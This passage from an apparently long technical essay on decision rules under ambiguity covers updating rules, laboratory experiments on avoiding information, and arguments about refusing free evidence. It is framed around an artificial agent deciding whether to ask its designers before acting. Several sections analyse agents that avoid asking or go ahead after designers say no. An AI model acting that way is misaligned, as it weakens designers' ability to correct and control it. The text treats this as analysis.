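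Epstein and Schneider use the same threshold for all news. Kovach, who calls the rule partial Bayesian updating, lets the threshold vary, so an agent can be slower to discard priors when the source is less reliable. The first of Kovach's two main axioms says that if an agent prefers a plan that gives it an option when E occurs and a sure amount otherwise to the sure amount in every case, it must still prefer the option to the sure amount after learning E. Under the second, an agent that keeps one prior must also keep every prior that made the news at least as probable.

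In the costly case, the likelihood of a yes runs from 0.32 to 0.68, so a threshold below 0.32/0.68, or about 0.47, discards no priors. The agent acts after one yes if its lowest remaining prior is above 1/3. A prior of 1/3 makes a yes 40% likely, so the agent acts when the threshold exceeds 0.40/0.68, or about 0.59. Just below this point the query is worth 0 to the agent, and just above it −1.6, the same as under maximum likelihood. Here the compromise only determines where the agent's behaviour changes, without softening the change, and that point would be different for another payoff or reliability.

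A threshold weakens the order effect but does not remove it. If the agent uses a threshold of 0.6 and updates after each answer, "yes, no" leaves a range of 0.35 to 0.8, and "no, yes" leaves 0.2 to 0.65. Epstein and Schneider avoid the effect by having the agent return to its initial set of priors each time and apply the threshold to everything it has observed.

Kovach proves that if two agents start with the same preferences, the one with the higher threshold is less ambiguity averse after the news. A designer who raises the threshold to help an agent learn therefore also makes it less cautious.

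Cheng's relative maximum likelihood is another compromise. It moves every prior in the set a fraction α of the way towards the best-fitting ones:

{ αP + (1 − α)Q : P fits E best, Q ∈ C }

The agent then updates the resulting priors. In the costly case, the lowest prior rises from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.6α, and the agent acts after one yes if α exceeds 2/9. When only one number is in doubt, this has the same effect as a threshold, since both methods raise the bottom of the range. Cheng also allows α to differ between events, partly because subjects in one experiment seemed to respond differently to good and bad news.

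The methods diverge when there is more than one unknown. In Kovach's example, an agent who doesn't know the probabilities of red, blue and yellow learns that a ball is not yellow. The priors are all the mixtures of three distributions, which give "not yellow" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. Cheng's method with α = 1/2 discards the distribution that gave 0.8 but keeps a mixture that gave only 0.65, because that mixture lies halfway between the best-fitting prior and another prior in the set. Kovach regards keeping a prior that predicted the news less well than a discarded one as a violation of a basic requirement. For a designer who wants to explain why an agent dropped a hypothesis, "it predicted the answers badly" is the easier reason to defend.

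The two extreme rules can agree with each other and still disagree with the threshold rule. In the same example, an agent that updates every prior and a maximum-likelihood agent are both indifferent between equal bets on red and on blue. An agent with a threshold of 1/2 prefers the bet on red, because it drops some priors that favoured blue but none that favoured red.

### Ambiguity aversion under maximum likelihood

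Heyen uses two urns to show an odder consequence of discarding priors. Each urn holds a white ball, a black ball and a third ball that is either white or black. A fair coin decided the third ball's colour in the risky urn, and nobody knows how it was chosen in the ambiguous urn. A bet on black pays a dollar.

Before any draws, a maxmin agent that considers every probability for the third ball values the bet at 50 cents on the risky urn and about 33 cents on the ambiguous one, which is ordinary ambiguity aversion. The agent then sees one black ball drawn from each urn and replaced. For the risky urn, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the third ball is black to 2/3, and the next bet on black is worth about 56 cents. For the ambiguous urn, the agent applies a likelihood threshold of 0.8. The probability that the third ball is black now ranges from 3/4 to 1, and the next bet on black is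 worth about 58 cents in the worst case.

The agent now prefers the ambiguous urn, although it has seen the same evidence about both. It is also more willing to bet on that urn than an expected-utility maximiser who began with even odds would be. Its attitude to ambiguity hasn't changed, because it still evaluates each bet by its worst remaining prior. But the best-fitting prior in its set gave probability 1 to the third ball being black, and the even prior fitted the evidence too poorly by comparison to be kept.

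Heyen makes the same comparison between two maxmin agents. One considers every probability for the third ball, and the other only those from 1/4 to 3/4. The agent with the narrower set is initially more willing to bet on black from the ambiguous urn, but less willing after the black draw. This reversal cannot happen under full updating, because a set of priors that lies inside another stays inside it after any news.

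The same happens in the costly case. After one yes, an expected-utility maximiser that started with p = 0.5 puts the probability that the designers want the plan at 0.8, and values the plan at 4. The maximum-likelihood agent, which started with every prior from 0.2 to 0.8, values it at 8.2. If an unwanted plan were worth −50, the expected-utility maximiser would wait after a yes, while the maximum-likelihood agent, which is supposed to be cautious, would go ahead.

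Heyen finds it hard to see why greater caution at the start should lead to greater boldness later. A defender of the rule might reply that an agent with a wide set has committed itself to less, so evidence should be free to move it further. But the evidence in this example is weak, since a black draw is only twice as likely if the third ball is black. A threshold under 3/4 would prevent the reversal here, but Heyen proves that for every threshold above 0, some urn and some series of draws produce a reversal of this kind. The agents only ever consider the next bet, so the reversal doesn't involve any disagreement between plans and later choices.

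### Scarce and fallible feedback

Designers who oversee an agent will usually answer few questions, and will get some wrong. Updating every prior is the better choice for a handful of answers about one plan with a severe downside, because the answers are too weak to discredit a prior. In the severe-downside case, one yes fits p = 0.2 about half as well as p = 0.8, and even an endless run of yeses would fit p = 0.2 a quarter as well. Such a run would show that the designers want this plan, but it would be weak evidence of how likely that was to begin with.

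An agent that uses full updating also benefits from a second answer. If it can ask two questions and act only when both answers are yes, its worst expected value is 0.64, whereas one question alone is worth 0. An agent that applies maximum likelihood to both answers together would follow the same policy, but it will not wait for the second answer if it can act on the first. Designers who must use maximum likelihood could reduce this problem by sending their answers in batches.

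The case for discarding priors is stronger when the record covers many plans. Suppose p is the share of similar plans that the designers want, and each prior fixes this share and treats the plans as independent. The designers have answered questions about ten earlier plans and said yes to seven. Full updating leaves the range for the eleventh plan at 0.2 to 0.8, and would do so even after ten thousand plans, because each prior's share is fixed. But a share of 0.2 fits the record about twenty times worse than a share of 0.8. With a threshold of 1/2 on the whole record, the agent keeps only shares above about 0.53, and acts if the designers say yes to the eleventh plan. Under strict maximum likelihood, the agent would assume a share of 0.8, which ten answers hardly justify.

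The designer could get a similar effect without a threshold by giving the agent priors that each assign probabilities to the possible shares, and having it update all of them. This keeps the advantages of full updating, but the designer has to decide how each prior distributes its probability. Rules like those of Hanany and Klibanoff avoid conflict with the plan the agent chose beforehand, but they do so by making the update depend on that plan.

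The choice of rule also affects how easily an interested adviser can steer the agent. Cheng examines an example by Beauchêne, Li and Li in which an adviser wants an agent to choose a high action over a middle or low one. With an ordinary policy for sending messages, the adviser can get the high action half the time. If the adviser uses one of two policies and conceals which, he can get an agent who updates every prior to choose the high action almost two thirds of the time.

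The scheme works only if the listener still considers a policy that was very unlikely to have produced the message. If the listener favours the best-fitting priors even slightly, the scheme fails and the adviser does worse than with the ordinary policy. But Cheng finds another scheme in which each message is equally likely under both policies, so the message gives no evidence of which one is in use. The adviser then gets the high action 60% of the time, whichever rule the listener follows.

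Honest designers of uncertain reliability pose the same difficulty. When the known probability is 0.6 and q lies between 0.5 and 0.9, an agent with a threshold below about 0.88 stops after a no and values the query at −2.2, while an agent with a higher threshold continues whatever the answer and values it at 0. No threshold makes the query worthwhile, but a log of the designers' earlier answers, checked against what they turned out to want, could. If the log showed that they are right at least 80% of the time, the query would be worth about 0.1 under full updating.

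## Experiments on avoiding information and on updating

Laboratory experiments show how people treat free information when they do not know the probabilities. A designer can use the results to learn which habits an agent might pick up by copying human choices, but not to decide whether the agent ought to have them. Using urns and small sums of money, experimenters can test the theory's prediction that ambiguity-averse people will give something up to avoid information that breaks a hedge. They can also infer from subjects' choices after news whether the subjects update every prior or only the priors that fit the news best.

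### Betting with and without the colour

In *A Test of Information Aversion*, Kops and Pasichnichenko (2020) had 115 people in Heidelberg bet on the contents of two boxes. Each box held 21 balls: five green balls marked 1, five blue balls marked 2, and eleven that were each either green and marked 3 or blue and marked 4. Participants did not know how many of the eleven were of each kind.

For the first box, participants chose between a bet on the low numbers (1 or 2) and a bet on the high numbers (3 or 4). Either bet paid 10 euros if it won and 4 if it lost. The chance of winning was exactly 10/21 for the low bet and 11/21 for the high bet, because each of the eleven balls was either a green 3 or a blue 4.

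For the second box, the experimenters drew a ball in front of everyone and showed its colour but not its number. Participants then chose between the same two bets on that ball, with 50 cents added to every payoff. Seeing the colour removed the hedge. A green ball had to be a 1 or a 3, and the box could contain anywhere from zero to eleven 3s. The chance of a low number therefore ranged from 5/16 to 1, and the chance of a high number from 0 to 11/16. The ranges were the same for a blue ball.

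Finally, each participant chose between the bet she had picked on the first box and the one she had picked on the second. An expected-utility maximiser who thought 3s and 4s equally likely would put the chance of a high number at 11/21 whether or not she knew the colour, so she would take the second bet for its extra 50 cents. But 71 of the 115 participants (61.7%) took the first.

Maxmin explains this choice if the set of priors is wide enough. A risk-neutral person who thought the box held between four and seven 3s would want 48 cents to accept knowing the colour, so the bonus would be just enough to persuade her. If she thought any number of 3s was possible, she would want about 1.27 euros, and the bonus would be too small.

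Two more choices, made with the colour hidden, measured ambiguity aversion. In one, participants could bet on drawing a 1, which was on five balls, or a 3, which was on anywhere from zero to eleven. In the other, a 4 also won under both bets, so the bet on 3 or 4 now had the known chance of winning. Kops and Pasichnichenko counted the 39 people who chose the known chance both times as ambiguity averse. Of these, 30 (76.9%) gave up the 50 cents, compared with 41 of the other 76 (54%).

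Refusal was therefore associated with ambiguity aversion, but more than half of those who refused were not classified as ambiguity averse. The measure may have missed some people who were. Another 56 participants chose the known chance only when it was about one half, which is close to the chance they faced in the choice about colour. However, someone with a single prior would choose the same way, because the box holds slightly more 3s than 1s on average. These two choices therefore can't distinguish people who dislike ambiguity only at even odds from people who don't mind it at all.

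The experiment may also not have measured a wish to avoid information. Participants could already see the colour when they made the final choice, and they were in effect choosing between known and unknown chances, as in Ellsberg's examples. Kops and Pasichnichenko consider this a strength, because nobody can unlearn a colour and their participants had experienced both situations. But we can conclude that a participant would have declined to see the colour only if we assume that she would have foreseen her later reaction. People may not foresee this, although the sophisticated agent in the earlier examples does so by definition.

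Several other explanations fit the data less well. Participants' estimates of the number of green balls did not differ significantly between the boxes, so they do not seem to have thought the second box was worse. Indifference doesn't explain the result either, since the result held when Kops and Pasichnichenko dropped everyone who reported the weakest possible preference. People who refused the informed bet also lost more confidence between the first choice and the second than people who accepted it (1.14 points against 0.41 on a five-point scale).

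About 36% of participants switched between low and high numbers after seeing the colour, but switching did not account for the refusals. The rate was not significantly higher among those who refused (39%) than among those who accepted (30%). This fits maxmin, under which a person can lose by seeing the colour even if she then makes the same bet.

The published account, *Testing negative value of information and ambiguity aversion* (Kops and Pasichnichenko, 2023), attributes the negative value to information that makes hedging impossible. It also reports that neither a wish to avoid complexity nor information of ambiguous reliability reproduces the results. The result on reliability fits poorly with the unclear-answer case, in which the agent avoids asking because it doesn't know how reliable the answer is.

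### Messages that may be true or false

Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019), in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, tested a case very close to that one on 91 Princeton undergraduates. Subjects first said how much they valued a 20-dollar bet on the colour of a ball from an urn with 50 balls of each of two colours. A computer then displayed a message naming the ball's colour. The message was true if a chip from a separate bag had one colour and false if it had the other, and nobody knew the mix of chips in the bag. In terms of the unclear-answer case, the known probability was 1/2 and the reliability could be anything from 0 to 1.

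Either message should therefore dilate (widen) the range of probabilities of winning, so ambiguity-averse subjects should value the bet less after seeing one and should pay to avoid it. Full Bayesian and maximum-likelihood updating give the same prediction here, as they do in the unclear-answer case. To measure the message's value in dollars, Shishkin and Ortoleva asked subjects to choose between betting without it and betting with it for a prize up to 5 dollars higher or lower.

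They identified each subject's attitude to ambiguity by comparing what she would accept for a bet on the 50–50 urn with what she would accept for one on an urn of unknown composition. The table shows their results for the 50–50 urn, leaving out two subjects who repeatedly gave answers that made no sense, such as preferring a chance of winning 20 dollars to 20 dollars for certain.

| Attitude to ambiguity | Subjects | Value of the bet after the message: lower / same / higher | Value of the message: negative / zero / positive |
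|---|---|---|---|
| Averse | 35 | 31% / 57% / 11% | 37% / 51% / 11% |
| Neutral | 37 | 3% / 68% / 30% | 43% / 51% / 5% |
| Seeking | 17 | 12% / 29% / 59% | 18% / 65% / 18% |

Most ambiguity-averse subjects did not react to the message, and about half put no value on it. The more strongly averse subjects were no more likely to react. Among averse subjects, 31% lowered their valuation, compared with only 3% of neutral subjects. The theory predicts such a gap, but measurement error could also produce it, because Shishkin and Ortoleva used the first valuation of the 50–50 bet both to classify subjects and to calculate the change. Someone who happened to name too high a price at first would look ambiguity averse and would also seem to lose from the message. This error would make the results look more consistent with the theory, so it can't explain why most averse subjects showed no loss.

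Ambiguity-seeking subjects did raise their valuations, by a median of 1 dollar, as the theory predicts for people who judge a bet by its best prior. The same error may have exaggerated this effect. Most of these subjects put no value on receiving the message, although the theory implies they should have been willing to pay for it.

When the urn itself had an unknown composition, 34% of averse subjects valued the bet more after the message and 17% valued it less. The theory makes no general prediction in this case, because the two unknowns can offset each other. Suppose red is 30% likely and the message 70% reliable under one prior, while red is 70% likely and the message 30% reliable under another. After a message of "red", the chance of red is one half under both priors, so no ambiguity remains.

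The published version, *Ambiguous information and dilation* (Shishkin and Ortoleva, 2023), reports the same main finding, that the bet's value does not change for ambiguity-averse people and rises substantially for ambiguity-seeking ones.

### Where the two experiments disagree

Kops and Pasichnichenko also could not reproduce their effect with messages of unknown reliability, so the two studies are consistent on that point. Their results differ on who dislikes information. In Heidelberg, ambiguity-averse subjects refused it more often than others did. In Princeton, 37% of ambiguity-averse subjects put a negative value on the message, but so did 43% of ambiguity-neutral subjects, who on any standard account had nothing to lose from it.

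The kind of information may explain the difference. People can easily dismiss a message that is as likely to be false as true, whereas the colour of a ball on the table is a fact about that ball. An expected-utility maximiser with no reason to think the message more likely true than false would also ignore it. The Princeton result therefore shows that ambiguity-averse people can disregard a message that seems worthless, but it is weaker evidence of how they would treat answers from designers who are right at least half the time.

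Shishkin and Ortoleva suggest two ways their subjects might have avoided the loss. They might have chosen a plan before seeing the message and stuck to it, as Hanany and Klibanoff's rules require. Or they might have used one of the standard rules but first decided whether the message was worth processing, and ignored it if it could only hurt them. Either way, they would behave like the resolute agent. An agent that did the same would not avoid the question in the unclear-answer case. But it would go ahead with the plan after a no, so its willingness to ask would give the designers no more control.

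There is some evidence against the first suggestion. Sticking to a plan can mean basing a choice partly on what would have happened if the answer had been different. This violates consequentialism, the principle that people should consider only outcomes that are still possible. Shishkin and Ortoleva note that Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort (2012), and later Bleichrodt and colleagues, found more support for consequentialism than for sticking to plans. In Heidelberg, too, 51% of the ambiguity-averse participants changed their bet after seeing the colour, compared with 28% of the others. Kops and Pasichnichenko point out that this agrees with Dominiak and colleagues' results.

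### Repeated draws from an unknown urn

Wada and Kato (2024), in *An Experiment for Dilation Property in Ambiguity*, tested for dilation using bets on a second draw from an urn, made after the first ball was put back. In their model, each draw widens the range of probabilities for the next, so ambiguity-averse people should value the bet less after the first draw, whatever colour comes up. They asked 66 Japanese students to imagine the first draw in one experiment, and used real draws with 41 subjects in a second.

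The results were the opposite of the prediction. In the second experiment, the first ball was blue, the winning colour. Of the 21 ambiguity-averse subjects, 15 then valued the bet more, while 17 of the 20 ambiguity-seeking subjects valued it less.

This is weaker evidence against dilation than it looks. Wada and Kato classified people by their initial value for the unknown urn minus their value for a known one, and measured their reaction to a draw by their value after it minus the same initial value. Someone who happened to state too low an initial value would look averse at first and then seem to become more optimistic. Chance errors would also make valuations zigzag from one draw to the next, and many did. Moreover, six blindfolded subjects had each emptied a randomly chosen bag of balls into the urn, so anyone who knew enough arithmetic could calculate the probability of each composition.

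Wada and Kato's own explanation is that many subjects expected one draw to affect the next. After the first draw in the second experiment, 16 subjects thought the colour not drawn had become more likely. The number of subjects who said that seeing the colour had made prediction harder rose from 1 after the first draw to 9 after the second, which Wada and Kato see as an indirect sign of dilation. This suggests that some people find news confusing, but feeling confused need not mean having a wider set of priors.

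### Every prior or only the best-fitting ones

The usual test of the two updating rules uses Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow. After a ball is drawn, the experimenter says that it is not yellow and offers a choice between bets on red and on blue. As in Suleymanov's similar example, a maxmin agent that updates every prior still prefers red, while one that uses maximum likelihood switches to blue.

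In *An experimental study of updating ambiguous beliefs*, Cohen, Gilboa and colleagues (2000) put this choice to 106 economics undergraduates, 44 in individual interviews and 62 in writing. About two thirds showed Ellsberg's pattern of ambiguity aversion before the news. Of the 76 students whose choices implied more than one prior, 42 (55%) then chose as full Bayesian updating predicts, 22 (29%) chose as maximum likelihood predicts, and 12 (16%) fitted neither rule.

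The 55% probably overstates the support for full updating. Full updating predicts that ambiguity-averse students, who preferred red before the news, will still prefer it afterwards, but students who ignored the news or stuck to an earlier plan would make the same choice. The 29% are stronger evidence, because they changed their minds in the direction that maximum likelihood predicts. The prizes were also imaginary, and the students may have understood the news in different ways. Cohen and colleagues distinguish between focusing existing beliefs on the balls that are still possible and treating the news as evidence about the urn. They suspect that the two require different updating rules.

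Other experiments suggest that how people update depends on the kind of information they receive. Bricet (2018), in *The price for instrumentally valuable information*, reports that Moreno and Rosokha found people overweighting draws from an urn of unknown composition, but updating roughly as Bayes' rule requires when the composition came from a known lottery. Maximum likelihood errs in the same direction, toward overweighting. Shishkin and Ortoleva report that Liang, however, found that people react too little to messages of uncertain reliability, especially to good news. An agent that imitated both habits would be too quick to conclude what designers want when it trusted their answers, and would learn too slowly from answers it did not trust.

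Shishkin and Ortoleva also describe an early version of *Reacting to ambiguous messages* (Kellner, Le Quement and Riener, 2022), in which people's reactions did depend on their attitude to ambiguity. But those people reacted much the same way when the reliability of a message came from a known lottery. Part of what looks like aversion to unknown reliability may therefore be difficulty combining several known probabilities.

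### Learning the unknown probability

In the unclear-intent case, an ambiguity-averse agent should welcome an answer, and may value it more than an expected-utility maximiser does. The evidence on people is mixed. Bricet reports that Trautmann and Zeckhauser's subjects gave up chances to learn about an unknown urn and bet on a known one instead, even when learning would have removed the ambiguity completely. Maxmin with foresight doesn't explain this choice, because someone who learns an urn's composition can then bet on the more common colour. The subjects may have avoided the unfamiliar urn without thinking about what they could learn from it. An agent with the same habit would do nothing in the unclear-intent case, even though it could ask.

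Other studies in Bricet's review found that people want to be certain. Ambuehl and Li's subjects strongly preferred information that settled a question, but they underreacted to smaller improvements in the quality of information. Eliaz and Schotter's subjects paid for information that could not change their decision.

Bricet proposed a more systematic test, but reported no data. People would say how much they would pay for samples of different sizes from an urn of unknown composition. They would commit in advance to how they would bet after each possible sample, so that doubts about their own later choices could not lower the price. Comparing their prices with those of people who could not commit would separate a dislike of ambiguity from a fear of how one would react to the sample.

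More information does not necessarily make people less pessimistic. In *Learning under ambiguity*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2013) had 64 finance students value options on shares newly listed on the New York Stock Exchange, after seeing more or less of the shares' price history. One option paid if the price fell by at least half a percent on a given day, and another paid if it did not. An expected-utility maximiser gives these two events weights that add up to one, so the amount by which a student's weights fall short of one measures pessimism.

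The shortfall did not shrink as the students saw more of the history, but they got better at distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones, and their choices moved closer to expected utility without reaching it. Baillon and colleagues note that difficulty telling likely events from unlikely ones can also represent a wide set of priors. On that reading, the students' sets narrowed. A longer record of designers' answers might also narrow the range of probabilities that an agent with human attitudes considers, while leaving it just as pessimistic about that range.

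## Whether refusing free information is irrational

In the unclear-answer case, the maxmin agent would give up as much as 1.5 to avoid a free answer from its designers. Critics of maxmin see such behaviour as a reason to reject the rule. They argue that a rational agent never gives anything up to avoid free evidence, and that an agent following maxmin sometimes does, so following maxmin is irrational.

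In *The ambiguity aversion literature* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein turned this argument against ambiguity aversion in general. They argued that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists consider absurd, such as aversion to information and sensitivity to sunk costs. In their view, a person who sees what her Ellsberg choices imply should be embarrassed by them.

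### What the argument assumes

Bradley and Steele defend the first premise by arguing that it is hard to see how money spent on avoiding free evidence could be well spent, because a sensible person who found the evidence unhelpful would ignore it. The premise also fits a common view of science. According to Bradley and Steele, the philosopher A. J. Ayer had two main tests for an account of scientific method, and one was whether it advised scientists to pursue free evidence.

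Evidence is free here in Good's sense, so hearing it changes neither the options nor their values. Someone could escape the argument by redefining free evidence as evidence that an agent following its own decision theory would never pay to avoid. The first premise would then hold for every theory and rule out none. Bradley and Steele reject this redefinition because Good's definition is intuitive and applies to many theories.

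The remark about ignoring unhelpful evidence supports the first premise less than it seems to, because the sophisticated agent would consider whether it would later ignore an answer of no.

The second premise is true, but maxmin alone does not produce the refusal. The agent also updates every prior, applies maxmin again after the answer, and foresees that it will do so but cannot commit in advance to choosing differently. Most replies to the argument change one of these features, though Siniscalchi's keeps them all.

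### Foreseeing one's own later choice

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's main example uses Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 black balls and 60 that are red or yellow in unknown proportion. A person can choose a bet that pays 10 dollars if the ball drawn is black or yellow, or one that pays 10 dollars if it is red or yellow. She values the red-or-yellow bet at 6.67 dollars because its chance of winning is known to be 2/3. She values the black-or-yellow bet at 3.33 dollars because its chance of winning could be as low as 1/3.

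Now suppose she can first learn whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the first bet wins on black, whose chance is now at least 1/3, and the second wins on red, whose chance could be 0. So she will bet on black. Since she foresees this, she values the choice with information at only 3.33 and prefers to choose without it.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replied that the decision maker gives up the information to keep control of the choice, so choosing now does not reveal a dislike of information. If she waited, she would decide by her later preferences instead of her present ones. Siniscalchi compares her to someone who prefers a 50% chance of $10 to a certain $2. That person need not like risk, because the gamble also has a higher average return.

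To find out how much she values information itself, we would have to let her commit to a plan both with and without the information. Information could then never hurt her, because she could commit to a plan that ignores it. Siniscalchi points out that this holds for anyone whose preferences are transitive and complete (she can compare any two plans). In the unclear-answer case, asking is worth 3 with commitment and 1.5 without it, so the whole loss comes from her inability to commit.

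In a variation on the urn example, information would be useful if she could commit to a plan. She can bet on black-or-yellow or on red, and may choose after hearing whether the ball is yellow. She would like to bet on red if it is not yellow and on black-or-yellow if it is, a plan that would win with a known chance of 2/3. But she knows she would bet on black after hearing "not yellow". Her inability to commit exactly cancels the benefit of the information, and she values both choices at 3.33. Siniscalchi reports another example in which it cancels only part of the benefit.

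Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated an appeal to commitment. A smoker who flushes away her cigarettes has good reason to bind herself, because thinking cannot remove a craving. An ambiguity-averse person, they argued, is bound only by a model she adopted to help her think about uncertainty, and she can change it. Siniscalchi agreed that she can drop a model if she dislikes the choices it implies, but replied that if she has thought it over and still prefers black after the news, a theorist who objects is only expressing a different taste.

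This defence justifies the refusal, which is the best choice for someone who will later bet on black. It leaves open whether betting on black is reasonable, given that she preferred the opposite beforehand and has learned only something she knew she might learn. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's reply is stronger against a designer than against a person. Nobody has to accept an artificial agent's decision rule as a fact about its character, since the designer chose the rule and could choose another.

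Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that the literature has not shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational responses to ambiguity. Nehring thinks a rational person should seek robust choices instead of avoiding ambiguity. Which choice is robust depends on the context, so a rational person may legitimately violate the usual consistency requirements. Ambiguity aversion, which Nehring calls "semi-rational", appears only if we insist on those requirements.

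### Permitting refusal without requiring it

Bradley and Steele explain the maxmin agent's refusal by treating its priors as members of a committee. Each member has a single prior, so by Good's theorem she would be willing to hear a free answer if she alone made the later choice. But the committee makes that choice, and it values each option as the member most pessimistic about that option does.

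In the unclear-answer case, a member who thinks the designers are 90% reliable insists on stopping after a no. A member who thinks they are 50% reliable foresees this and objects to asking. The first member would still rather ask, because acting only on a yes is worth 4.3 to her. If the range of reliabilities ran from 10% to 90%, the committee would do nothing after either answer, and every member would vote against asking. Changing how the committee evaluates asking would not help then, because the problem is how it chooses after the answer.

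Bradley and Steele therefore look for a different decision rule. They begin with three claims that cannot all be true: paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, rational agents may have imprecise beliefs, and every plausible rule for such beliefs sometimes allows an agent to pay. They keep the last two and weaken the first. They argue that a rational agent may sometimes refuse free evidence, but that its decision rule must never require refusal.

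Maxmin fails this weaker test. Bradley and Steele favour maximality, a rule that excludes an option only if some other option is better under every prior. E-admissibility, proposed by the philosopher Isaac Levi, is slightly stricter because it permits an option only if it is best under at least one prior. In ordinary cases the two rules permit the same options. Bradley and Steele credit Seidenfeld (2004), a critic of maxmin, with a general comparison of how maxmin and E-admissibility treat free evidence.

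Under both rules, the agent in the unclear-answer case must go ahead after a yes. After a no, going ahead is best if the reliability q is below 5/7 and stopping is best if it is higher, so the agent may do either. It therefore can't tell beforehand what asking will be worth. If q is 0.5, asking is worth 3 if the agent will ignore a no and 1.5 if it will obey. If q is 0.9, the values are 3 and 4.3. Not asking is always worth 3, so neither asking nor not asking is clearly better, and both rules permit either. The agent may even pay up to 1.5 to avoid the answer, but neither rule requires it to.

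Bradley and Steele prove that this holds generally for maximality. By Good's theorem, an agent with only one prior from the set would expect to do at least as well by learning first. The choices it would make after each answer are also permitted for the agent with the whole set. So, under that prior, learning could turn out at least as well as not learning, and refusal can't be clearly better.

A drawback is that the agent can no longer rank every pair of options. Bradley and Steele argue that a theory of imprecise beliefs has to give up either complete rankings or independence. Wakker showed that people who violate independence will sometimes refuse free information. Bradley and Steele prefer to give up complete rankings, and think the best a plausible rule can do is never require the agent to refuse free information.

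E-admissibility can permit more than one option, but the agent has to take one, so a designer who adopts it to avoid the refusal also has to choose a rule for breaking ties. If the rule is maxmin, the agent will stop after a no, and it will still refuse to ask because asking has a worst value of 1.5. If the rule is to use the middle of the agent's range, 0.7, the agent will go ahead after a no and be indifferent about asking.

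### Trusting one's better-informed self

Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, looks for a different sense in which an agent with many priors can value evidence. The agent might defer to its better-informed later self, as a patient defers to a doctor. An agent with a single prior defers to an expert if, on the supposition that the expert gives a claim a certain probability, the agent gives it the same probability. Skyrms placed this condition on learning. An agent that updates a single prior by Bayes' rule always defers to the later self that has heard the answer.

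The natural extension to sets of priors replaces the single probability with a range, and this conflicts with dilation. If the designers' reliability runs from 0.1 to 0.9, the agent knows that whichever answer it hears, its probability that they want the plan will also run from 0.1 to 0.9. To defer to its later self, it would have to adopt that range now, although it knows the probability is exactly one half. Molinari notes that some philosophers have used this conflict to argue against imprecise probabilities.

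Molinari instead rejects this principle of deference and proposes two others, called Strong and Weak Total Trust. Agents with sets of priors defer to their informed selves under both. This helps answer the charge that they do not respect evidence, but Molinari acknowledges that they may still pay to avoid it. An agent can regard its later beliefs as expert and still prefer not to let them guide its choice.

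Another response attributes the problem to how the agent updates its beliefs. If its updating rule violates a weak reflection principle, which links present beliefs to expected later ones, avoiding evidence can be rational when each choice is judged by the agent's beliefs at the time. A norm that governs choices over time could prevent this. According to Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Das (2023) proposes a decision rule for agents with imprecise beliefs and defends the value of free evidence for agents that follow it.

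### Keeping to a plan

A resolute agent solves the problem more directly by keeping to the policy it judged best before asking. In the unclear-answer case, it goes ahead even after a no, so the answer is worth 0 instead of −1.5.

Çelen (2012) extended Blackwell's comparison of experiments to maxmin agents that choose their policies in advance. Li and Zhou later extended it to other kinds of ambiguity aversion.

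Ye defends a more general principle: when evidence is free, having more is always at least as good as having less for an agent that is certain it will follow the plan that was best beforehand. Ye argues that this is because evidence makes an agent more flexible. For example, without a weather forecast you can only plan to carry an umbrella or not to carry one, but with a forecast you can also plan to carry it only if rain is forecast, or only if it isn't.

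A better forecast leaves you with the same four plans for responding to it, but some of them can match the weather more closely. If the forecast is always right, you can carry an umbrella on exactly the days when it rains, which you can't do if it is right only 70% of the time. Ye proves that a more informative experiment allows every weather-based plan, meaning one described by how your actions depend on the weather, that a less informative experiment allows. The converse also holds, so having more evidence is equivalent to having more weather-based plans.

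Ye's principle also covers agents that refuse information when the probabilities are known. In one example, a cautious agent follows Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which can give less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. This agent squares that chance. The three states have probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The first lottery pays 2, 1 and 0 in these states, and the second pays −1, 4 and 0.

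The agent values the first lottery at about 0.28 and the second at 0.14. If it learns that the third state is false, it values them at 1.11 and 1.22, so it switches to the second. If it learns that the third state is true, both lotteries pay nothing. Learning would therefore give it the second lottery's payoffs in every state. It now ranks the second lottery lower, so it refuses the information. A resolute agent would accept the information and still take the first lottery.

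When the agent in the unclear-answer case hears a no, being resolute means going ahead, which it now assesses as having a worst value of −2.6, when it could stop and get 0. It may seem strange to follow a plan that one now thinks worse than the alternative. But the agent allowed for a no when it compared the policies, and nothing since then has shown that comparison to be mistaken.

The more serious doubt is whether the agent will follow the plan. Bradley and Steele compare a sophisticated agent to Odysseus, who has himself tied to the mast because he knows that the sirens' song would make him jump overboard. He would rather stay untied and not jump, but he can't choose that now. Ye's principle does not settle this dispute, because it applies to agents that are certain they will keep to their plans and does not show that a rational agent must have this certainty.

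### Discarding priors to protect the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, found another way to keep the original plan. Their agents still apply maxmin after an answer, but update only some of their priors, chosen so that the plan they judged best beforehand remains best. The agents therefore need no special resolve to follow it.

Hanany and Klibanoff illustrate this with an urn of 120 balls. Forty are black, and the agent thinks between 30 and 50 are red and the rest yellow. As in Ellsberg's example, the agent prefers betting on black to betting on red if yellow pays nothing, but prefers betting on red if yellow pays a prize under both bets.

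The agent then learns that the ball is not yellow. If it updates every prior, the chance of black ranges from 4/9 to 4/7, and it prefers black in both cases, which contradicts its plan in the second. Under Hanany and Klibanoff's rules, it keeps only priors that make black at least as likely as red in the first case, and only priors that make red at least as likely as black in the second. Its beliefs after the same news therefore depend on what the bets would have paid if the ball had been yellow.

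A posterior of exactly one half would support both plans, so Hanany and Klibanoff add a third option to show that the difference cannot be avoided. This option pays 19/36 of the prize if the ball is not yellow, and adding it leaves the agent's original choices unchanged. But to keep preferring its planned bets to the new option, the agent must now put the chance of black at 19/36 or more in the first case and at 17/36 or less in the second. No set of priors satisfies both requirements.

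The rules work the same way in the unclear-answer case. Before the designers answer, the best policy is to go ahead whatever they say. After a no, the plan is worth 10 − 14q, so going ahead remains best only if the agent drops every reliability above 5/7, or about 71%. After a yes, the agent has no reason to drop any and still considers reliabilities up to 90%.

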